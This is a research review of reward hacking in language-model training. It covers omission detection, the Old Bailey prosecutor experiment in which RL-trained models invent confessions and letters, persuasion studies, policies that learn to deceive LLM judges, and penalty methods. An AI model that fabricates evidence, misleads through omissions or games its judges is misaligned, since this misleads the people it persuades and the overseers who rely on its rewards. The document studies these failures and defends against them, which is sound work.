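A reordered story still contains the facts needed to expose it when compared with the source, but an omission is harder to notice because the decisive fact is missing from the text. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as an accurate claim that leaves out "critical hidden evidence", meaning information that would make the claim's implied conclusion much less plausible.

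One of their examples is a politician who says unemployment is at a 50-year low and that this shows the government's policies are working. Official figures support the low rate. The politician doesn't mention that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, or that many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count. The politician also leaves out strong job growth in hospitality and retail, but that omission doesn't mislead anyone about the policies.

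To tell these omissions apart, a checker needs facts from outside the text, a good guess at what readers will conclude, and a way to judge whether a missing fact would change that conclusion. In the watch example, the checker needs the manual and has to realize that the shopper will take the 30-metre rating as a yes.

TRACER, Tang, Wang and Tung's system, works roughly as follows. It separates the evidence that a claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out, and infers the claim's implied conclusion. It then lists the assumptions behind that conclusion and checks, for each one, whether the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were false. If it would not, TRACER looks for unmentioned evidence that bears on the assumption.

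In a test on 2,000 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, adding TRACER to HiSS, a verifier that splits claims into smaller ones, raised the share of half-truths it found from 37.9% to 66.8%. About 55% of the claims it labelled half-true were in fact half-true, much the same as without TRACER.

An ablation suggests that each step helps. With HiSS alone, the F1 score for half-truths, which combines precision and recall, was 44.4. Inferring the implied conclusion raised it to 50.9, and listing assumptions raised it to 61.2 but caused more false alarms. Keeping only the assumptions that affected the conclusion left the half-truth score almost unchanged, at 60.5, and improved results across all labels.

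These results depend on evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, in which a journalist had already found the facts that the politician left out. A developer training a model on millions of questions won't have such an article for each one.

### When the checker has to find the missing fact

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, removed part of this advantage by making the checker search a collection of about 42,000 documents. In their system, one model builds the best case for a claim, another looks for missing context in the same evidence, and a third gives the verdict.

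| Half-truth F1 | Evidence supplied | Evidence retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 51.1 | 41.5 |
| Debate | 61.1 | 56.5 |

The debate helped most when the evidence was incomplete. When the evidence was supplied, it was no better at finding half-truths than TRACER, which scored 61.5 with HiSS in the same comparison. Retrieving more passages also helped. On a sample of 150 claims, the debate's score rose from 41.8 with one passage to 61.5 with 20.

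A checker that looks harder for omissions can penalize honest claims. The researchers report that the critic sometimes raised minor objections that turned a "true" verdict into "half-true". Adding a third debater to the standard two lowered F1 on true claims from 46.8 to 30.0 in the small sample. If developers used such a checker as a reward, a policy might learn to add caveats to every correct answer.

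Every short text omits facts, so an omission isn't suspicious in itself. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares news articles with other coverage to find omissions, and sorts them into eight types. One type, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than in misinformation. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews with the full story and looks for accurate previews whose omissions change how readers interpret the story. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) reconstructs the missing fact as a sentence, which would at least give a human rater something definite to check.

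### Why access to the source is not enough

Judge models can overlook omissions even when they have the full source. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with some lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The best average F1 was 71.2. Three models were also asked to find inserted lines, and they scored at least 86 on code changes and about 99.5 on poems. Marking each deletion with a placeholder improved detection considerably. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism has trouble with deletions because a gap contains no text to attend to.

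Those models are now old, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in a more realistic task. The judge models received transcripts of medical consultations and pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Across eight judging designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically did not make the judges reliable enough to use on single notes.

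Changing the task helped more. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. Running these steps separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Asking for both steps in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Most omissions still went unnoticed, including those where the note mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

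Listing the expected facts first amounts to writing a rubric from the source. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, do this for general questions by retrieving documents, extracting facts and having a judge rate each fact's relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. They convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, giving $r_k$ and $s_k$ for fact $k$, and calculate

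$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_k m_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k}, \qquad m_k = a r_k + b s_k$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer covers the fact and 0 if it doesn't, and $a$ and $b$ set how much each rating counts. Unlike VeriScore's recall, this gives no credit for facts outside the list.

The weights can still favour a misleading answer. Suppose that a judge gives the watch facts these ratings:

| Fact | Relevance | Importance to the topic | Weight if both count equally |
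|---|---|---|---|
| The rating excludes swimming | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The watch has a 30-metre rating | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| The case is steel | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

An answer that gives the rating and the steel case but omits that the rating excludes swimming scores 0.63. An answer that gives only the exclusion scores 0.38, though it is the one that would stop the shopper from swimming with the product. If only relevance counts, the first answer scores 0.43 and the second, more useful answer scores 0.57.

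Importance ratings may be unstable. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same medical details, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With written grading rules and a different pair of models, kappa was 0.66. To reward complete answers, a developer would therefore need both clear rules for which omissions matter and a source that contains the missing facts.

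## Models trained to persuade from a fixed body of evidence

Court records come close to a fixed body of evidence, because they list the evidence that both sides brought. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turned old criminal trials into a game in which one model, the prosecutor, argues for a conviction and is rewarded for changing a juror's mind. Persuasion is a side effect of ordinary approval training, but this experiment shows what hard training produces when persuasion is the only thing rewarded and the policy can choose its content freely. It doesn't test a protocol that neutralizes presentation, because the juror read every argument in the prosecutor's own words.

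### A prosecutor, a juror and a list of evidence

The trials took place at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, between 1674 and 1913. Each of the 1,221 games has a short account of the case and a fixed list of evidence. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, plays the prosecutor. A larger Qwen model plays the juror and sees the account but not the evidence list. The prosecutor argues three times, and after each argument the juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty and explains its estimate.

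The reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's starting belief in guilt, $\mu_3$ is the belief after the third argument, and $r_f$ is a score for using the right format. Wei and colleagues trained each prosecutor with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,121 trials and kept the other 100 for testing. They used two kinds of juror. A neutral juror started at 0.5, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof.

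The prosecutor was asked to be honest about what it presented. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was true. The juror therefore had no reason to look for invented evidence and no way to detect it.

The same Qwen model that played the juror then acted as judge and checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. These 11 include false information (stating a fact that is not on the list), misrepresentation (distorting an item that is on the list) and belief coercion (dictating the probability or verdict the juror should reach). The judge also counted fabricated claims, which had to be specific new facts, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. Unjustified inferences from real evidence did not count.

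### From one invention per trial to six

The smaller prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 training steps. The largest possible increase was 0.9, so after training the juror was about 96% sure of guilt on average. The larger prosecutor's average increase went from 0.37 to 0.86.

Training the models to persuade raised the number of claims they fabricated from about one per game to more than six. It also raised the number of different misaligned strategies they used per game by more than 25%.

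In one test case, two men, Ackerman and Gutteridge, are accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the trained prosecutor's first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45, explaining that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its second argument, the prosecutor produced a note in Gutteridge's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a public house, although every trial in the collection dates from 1913 or earlier.

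A claim checker with the evidence list would have rejected the note and the video, but a neutral rewrite would have kept them. The example also shows a risk in letting a policy read its rater's reasons, because the prosecutor invented the kind of proof the juror had said was missing.

The smaller prosecutor used false information in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. A likely reason is that real evidence can largely convince a neutral juror, while a stubborn juror demands a kind of proof that the list may not contain. The jurors differed in both starting beliefs and instructions, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

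Telling raters to be more sceptical may therefore backfire if they still can't check anything. For example, if a shopper wants hard proof that a watch is safe to swim with, the assistant has a stronger incentive to invent a trial of 214 watches.

Training also made both prosecutors fabricate substantially more claims in two tasks they had never trained on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with five possible features, such as a garage or a basement. In the other, a nutritionist gives a patient advice based on five facts about energy levels. The housing result deserves more weight because it comes from 211 games, while the nutrition test has only 28, all built from the same few facts.

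*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated markets, elections and social media. Training that raised sales by 6.3% came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. These problems appeared even when the models were explicitly told to remain truthful, much as the prosecutors invented evidence after being asked to be honest.

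### Honest arguments also worked

Strategies other than making things up also won over the juror. Wei and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 42 strategies was associated with a higher final belief in the juror, using 8,800 games the two models played against the stubborn juror. The prompts varied, and some required the prosecutor to use only one specified strategy.

A simple correlation would be misleading, because some defendants are easy to convict whatever the prosecutor says, and some prompts produce better arguments in general. For game $i$, let $y_i$ be the juror's final belief and let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if the prosecutor used strategy $k$ and 0 if not. The adjusted correlation is

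$$r_k = \mathrm{Corr}\left(x_{ik} - a^{(k)}_{c} - b^{(k)}_{g},\;\; y_i - a^{(y)}_{c} - b^{(y)}_{g}\right)$$

where the $a$ terms remove what is typical of that combination of model and prompt, and the $b$ terms remove what is typical of that trial. A positive value means that jurors tended to be more convinced when the prosecutor used the strategy than when it argued the same case, under comparable conditions, without it.

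Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training increased these three the most. Several legitimate strategies also had positive correlations, including logical appeals and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point). The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of persuading the juror, so training could reinforce whichever strategies were easiest for the policy to produce.

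The fixed list of evidence may explain why honest argument wasn't enough. Once a prosecutor has presented its best evidence and drawn the obvious conclusions, it can't gain much more honestly, but it can always invent another witness.

The correlations don't prove that any strategy changed the juror's belief. Prosecutors often used several strategies together. They also saw the juror's belief after each argument, so they may have turned to invention when an honest case was failing, which would make invention look less effective than it was.

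For content-level persuasion, the more important gap in the list of strategies is that it has no category for leaving out evidence that favours the defendant. It also counts framing, and presenting information that confirms the juror's existing beliefs, as legitimate. A prosecutor that selected only damaging facts and reported them accurately would therefore not be recorded as using any illegitimate strategy. We can learn about invented evidence from this experiment, but very little about paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

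### Lying or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues call a false confession deception if the prosecutor can still tell that it isn't on the list, and hallucination if the prosecutor can no longer tell what is. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims from the untrained prosecutor and from versions saved at steps 50 and 100, then asked all three versions whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

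They asked the model in two ways whether its invented claim was true. In the direct version, the model received the case and the evidence list outside the game. In the other, it saw a replay of the trial up to the argument containing the invention, where the judge interrupted with a question the model had to answer truthfully. If the model calls its own claim false, it could have recognized the invention, which points to deception. If it calls the claim true, it may have made an honest mistake.

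Both kinds of answer were common enough for Wei and colleagues to conclude that fabrication comes from both sources. Three patterns stood out:

- Any given version of the model found it easier to recognize inventions from late in training than inventions from early on.
- Later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognizing the same inventions.
- Models accepted more false claims when they were back in the prosecutor's role than when they answered outside the game.

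The direct question gives better evidence of honest error than the replayed trial. A prosecutor that has just lied to a juror might well lie again when the judge interrupts, so a wrong answer there could be either a mistake or more deception. But the direct question isn't conclusive. The error rate covers only fabricated claims, so a model that had become more inclined to call any damaging statement true would also appear worse at spotting inventions. And a model that recognizes an invention when asked about it may not have considered whether the claim was true while writing it.

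A checker that compares each claim with the evidence will reject an invented note whether or not the prosecutor believed it was real. But methods that rely on the policy's beliefs could miss an invention that the policy believes. The Bullshit Index, for instance, compares a model's claims with its beliefs, so a false claim that the model has come to believe would look sincere. Asking a model to report its own inventions has the same weakness.

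The results also suggest keeping the checker separate from the policy. If developers used the latest version of the policy to check its own claims, the checker would get worse as training went on. A frozen copy from before training would avoid that decline, though the model made mistakes then too.

The claims that prosecutors invented late in training were easier to spot, which is mildly encouraging. Hard training made the prosecutors invent more claims, but not subtler ones. However, the juror never checked any claims, so it would not have rewarded subtler inventions.

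### Teaching the model to recognize inventions

If prosecutors mostly invented evidence by mistake, teaching them to recognize inventions should help. Wei and colleagues tried this by also training the model to label statements as true or false. They used 481 examples of each of four kinds: the model's own earlier inventions, real items from the evidence lists, real items with one detail changed, and paraphrased real items. The last two kinds prevented the model from relying on length or style. Length would otherwise have been a clue, because the inventions averaged fewer than ten words and the real items more than thirty.

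The models learned to identify fabricated claims almost perfectly, but in the game they used about as many misaligned strategies as models trained without the extra task. They still used fabricated claims when the reward favoured it. This weakens the idea that honest error was the main cause, but doesn't refute it, because a skill learned by answering true-or-false questions may not carry over to writing a speech.

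### Guidance, clean examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues compared three other remedies. The one that needed the fewest resources was guidance in the prompt that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this guidance lowered the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

They also fine-tuned some models on 614 games in which the judge model had found no misaligned strategy. Misaligned strategies fell by 19.2% and 27.2% when the games came from the model itself, and by 45.1% and 16.4% when they came from GPT-5.4-mini.

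Most of this benefit disappeared once training for persuasion began, as the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples remained somewhat better than the rest. In one game, a prosecutor given the full guidance wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then presented an invented letter dated 1 November 1849, "just one week before" an assault that took place on 3 November.

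The third remedy changed the reward itself by subtracting 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the judge model found:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the prosecutor used misaligned strategy $k$ at any point in the game. All the runs with this penalty also had the guidance in the prompt. These are the changes after 200 steps:

| Remedies combined | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
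|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The full combination gave the best trade-off, which Wei and colleagues rate as comparable to that of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The examples probably helped by giving the policy honest arguments good enough for training to reinforce. Examples from the model itself gave little lasting advantage.

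Penalizing dishonesty still made the models less persuasive. Without a penalty, training had increased the belief shift by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Part of the lost persuasiveness is desirable, since a juror should not become 96% sure of guilt on weak evidence.

The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, which include false information and misrepresentation. One reason may be that $x_k$ in the formula records only whether a strategy appeared, so ten invented facts incur the same 0.3 penalty as one. If invention is the only misaligned strategy in a game, it increases the model's net reward whenever it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. That is most likely when the real evidence is weak, which is also when a conviction is most likely to be wrong. A penalty for each invented claim, as in a claim-by-claim score, would at least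 discourage further inventions after the first.

The reductions are also less certain than they look. The same judge model set the penalties during training and counted the strategies afterwards, so some of the apparent improvement could come from arguments it misclassified. Human annotators reviewed its verdicts on 30 games, including some from models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. That is reassuring, but the annotators saw the verdicts before giving their own, and the penalized models in the sample had trained for only 100 steps.

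In the case of the stolen bag, the penalized prosecutor relied on real evidence, such as the discovery of the clothes under the bed and the two men's denials, and the juror's belief rose to 0.35 and then 0.82. But in the two rounds that Wei and colleagues print, its arguments still left out Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room herself. That testimony might have weakened the case against Gutteridge, and nothing in the reward favored including it.

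### Do more claims persuade people?

The juror was a language model, as were the shoppers, voters and readers in many similar experiments. The best evidence on people comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers rated 466,769 claims made by the models using automated fact-checking, which they validated against professional fact-checkers.

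Each model received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling, moral reframing and other psychological techniques did less well. Across the eight instructions, the average correlation between the number of checkable claims per conversation and persuasion was 0.77, with wide uncertainty (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change.

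Hackenburg and colleagues also applied some optimization pressure to the models. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. For two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

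Picking the best of 12 replies is light optimization pressure, with a KL divergence of about 1.6 per reply, but it still shifted content in the expected direction. The extra claims can explain only a small part of the gain, because 1.15 extra claims at 0.30 points each add about 0.35 points. The reward model presumably also favoured better-chosen facts, better wording or both.

Accuracy fell much further when Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive choices of model, instruction and training:

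| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These figures imply roughly 16 accurate claims per conversation instead of about five, and nearly seven inaccurate ones instead of one. A score based on precision alone would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. But a score like VeriScore's, which also rewards the number of supported claims, would rise from about 0.46 to 0.82 with a quota of $K = 15$. A developer using this score would see the most persuasive and least accurate conversations as a large improvement.

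### People didn't notice the inaccurate claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team, looked more closely at why models persuade so well. In text conversations about UK policy, the models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

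When the researchers limited the models to messages about as short and as slow as the debaters', the models' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving them level with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so this result can't separate their effects on persuasion. In a further analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

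The models' advantage doesn't seem to come from a confident tone. They used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce their lead. A neutral rewrite that removed only emphatic words and hedges would probably have preserved most of the advantage. This is an inference from the wording of the originals, because no participant in either study saw neutralized text.

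Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Human raters who can't look anything up would therefore probably reward invented details along with real ones, even in plain prose.

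But false claims were not more persuasive than true ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information. Its claims became slightly less accurate, but its effect on opinion did not increase. The researchers also found no positive link between persuasion and the number of inaccurate claims after accounting for the total number of claims. They suspect inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims.

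This seems to conflict with the Old Bailey results, where false information was associated with higher belief in guilt. The difference may be due to how much true material is available. Someone arguing about immigration or housing has so many true facts to draw on that inventing one adds little. A prosecutor with little evidence and no confession has much more to gain from inventing one. If that is right, training against a claim checker will push models hardest to invent facts on narrow questions with little true evidence to cite, such as whether a particular watch has ever survived a swim. On broad questions, a model can satisfy the checker and still persuade by choosing which true facts to present.

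## Stronger judges and penalties revised during training

Many of the failures described so far involved judges that were easy to fool, or rules that stayed fixed while the policy changed. Researchers have tried using better judges and revising the rules during training, though without neutralizing the answers first.

### A judge that reasons before grading

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it writes out an analysis before giving a grade. They had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, grade about 164,000 answers as the "gold-standard" judge, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the results. Non-reasoning judges learned to give only the grade, while reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written analysis.

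Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts. With non-reasoning judges, the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to write outputs that deceived judge models. One policy did so consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected.

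The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, did well on both the creative writing prompts and the benchmark's other prompts.

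Arena-Hard reports scores with and without a statistical correction for style:

| Policy's training judge | Prompts | Uncorrected | Corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades single answers | Creative writing | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| Grades single answers | Hard questions | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Compares pairs | Creative writing | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Compares pairs | Hard questions | 97.2% | 86.2% |

The correction didn't expose either policy, and it raised the first one's scores. The researchers applied it only after training, so the results don't show what a policy would learn from corrected scores.

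### Agreement before training was a poor guide

The small judges' agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect, gave little warning of what would happen in training:

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Over-optimized in a similar way |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's analysis | 86.0 | Over-optimized in a similar way |
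| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's analysis | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's analysis | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The gold judge wrote the rubrics, one for each prompt. The rubrics improved the 14B judge's agreement but didn't protect it from over-optimization. The 14B judge still gave one overall grade, so this doesn't test scoring each criterion separately.

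Learning from the gold judge's analysis made the difference, perhaps because a small judge that imitates a larger one's reasoning may also acquire its blind spots. A policy that learns to deceive the small judge can then deceive the larger one. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the success against GPT-4.1 suggests that the weakness is more widespread.

The reasoning judges would have passed a test that checked only whether the reference judge's scores kept rising, because the reference judge was fooled too. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark.

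### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges they are worth is

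$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation between the judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. At the same correlation, a panel of three, like the reference panel Mahmoud and colleagues used, would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

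A separate analysis, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Both analyses used fixed sets of answers. Training can make these errors worse because it pushes the model toward answers that judges wrongly accept.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on school mathematics problems. A Qwen3 model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and trained on its own verdicts. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges from other model families. Before training, a panel that passed an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it passed 44% of the wrong answers. After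 training, it passed 65% on average over three runs, and 55% in the run with the smallest increase.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly structured, but they contained arithmetic mistakes. Rewriting them in a neutral style would therefore not have fixed the main problem.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using a format that suppressed the model's reasoning. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy is

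$$(1-a)f - am \leq 1-a$$

A policy that is nearly always right has few chances to deceive its judge, and the danger is greatest on questions the policy usually gets wrong. When the model could reason normally, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example of a convincing wrong answer that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted. In the problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A claim checker that did the arithmetic would have rejected the total but passed the other two claims.

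Wang trained two small policies against a range of judges, in 12 pairings. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. When Wang based the reward on the correct answers instead of a judge, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain with that reward either, so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judges.

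Stronger judges limited the damage. Late in training, a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 47%. But Llama and OLMo judges about the size of the larger Qwen judge accepted 76% and 89%, so size alone doesn't reliably predict how many wrong answers a judge will accept.

### Answering before judging

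Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer was much more effective than adding judges. This lowered the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Simply telling the judge to recompute the answer had not worked, apparently because it could still see the policy's answer, which influenced its calculation. When Zhou used the new procedure as the training reward, the judge continued to reject wrong answers throughout training.

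A judge that works out the answer independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7% here.

This works best when the answer is a number or a single choice. A judge with the watch's manual could first decide that the watch isn't safe for swimming and reject an answer that says it is. But if an answer mentions only the 30-metre rating, the judge has nothing to compare with its own conclusion. For open-ended questions, the judge could instead list the facts a good answer needs before reading the policy's answer. In Fox and colleagues' tests on clinical notes, a similar list accounted for about a third of the improvement in finding omissions, and checking each fact separately accounted for the rest.

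### Writing penalties as training goes on

A better judge can still have weaknesses that nobody foresaw. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore add new rules as the policy develops bad habits. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a list of penalties:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their reward scores and whether each scored above or below the average for its prompt.
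2. The proposer looks for faults in the higher-scoring answers and describes each one as a rule. A rule needs evidence from at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards rules that overlap with existing penalties. At most one new rule joins the list each time.
4. A smaller judge model checks every new answer against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

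The training reward is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $B_t$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer breaks rule $j$.

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counseling, it wrote replies to patients, and the reward model predicted the preferences of clinical psychologists. In creative writing, the reward model predicted people's preferences between stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for writing.

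| Task and method | Best score | Average late in training | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the policy trained with Dynalize was still better at step 200 than the other policy was at its peak. Its scores also fell after peaking, but only about two-fifths as far as the other policy's. Dynalize therefore made longer training worthwhile, though it did not eliminate over-optimization.

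GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also scored both benchmarks, so it might have favoured answers that followed its own rules. Two other judge models also rated the counseling conversations and preferred the policy trained with Dynalize. Their agreement makes that bias a less likely explanation, but judges can share a preference as easily as an error, and Baldo and colleagues report no clinicians' ratings of these conversations. For the stories, they report only GLM 5.2's scores.

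### What the penalties suppressed

Most of the 20 counseling penalties were for repetitive or cumbersome habits, such as asking several questions at once, interrupting sentences with dashes, or repeating the patient's words at length. Without penalties, over 90% of replies at the end of training broke at least one of these rules, and the average reply broke more than four, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. The share of replies starting with "Okay" reached about 60% without penalties. In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

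About half of the late-training gain in the counseling score came from one rating, which measured whether replies sounded natural and avoided stock phrases. Ratings for clinical accuracy and ethical conduct improved much less.

Several penalties addressed content by discouraging scientific explanations that the patient hadn't asked for, which are close to filler claims even when true. Revision can therefore catch filler that follows a recognizable pattern. But none of the counseling penalties concerned invented facts or missing information. Two discouraged hedging, which could make replies clearer but also remove useful signs of uncertainty.

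*EvoRS* (2026) also revises the reward during training. In a writing task, answers containing placeholders and leftover template text still earned high rewards, so *EvoRS* added a penalty. In role-play, the reward barely distinguished between very different continuations, so *EvoRS* rewrote the criteria to cover the consequences of the latest turn. Such methods can add criteria, whereas rubric dropout, as Yang and colleagues use it, only hides existing ones.

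A policy may return to an old exploit after its penalty has been removed, so revising the penalties requires some record of past exploits. *AMARIS* (2026) instructs the model revising the rubric to check whether an exploit has appeared before and, if so, to penalize it more heavily. An earlier system, DR Tulu, described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), also writes negative rules for exploits it detects during training.

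### Retraining the reward model

If Dynalize can identify what the reward model wrongly rewards, developers might use its findings to repair the reward model permanently. Baldo and colleagues tried this by adding about 15,000 new pairs of counseling replies to the original 30,000 or so training examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply broke none of the discovered rules and scored high on the original reward model, while the rejected reply broke at least one rule.

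The retrained reward model predicted preferences on the test set about as well as before (78.6% compared with 78.5%). A new policy trained on it still improved on the counseling benchmark at first, then declined as its reward kept rising. Adding Dynalize again gave better results.

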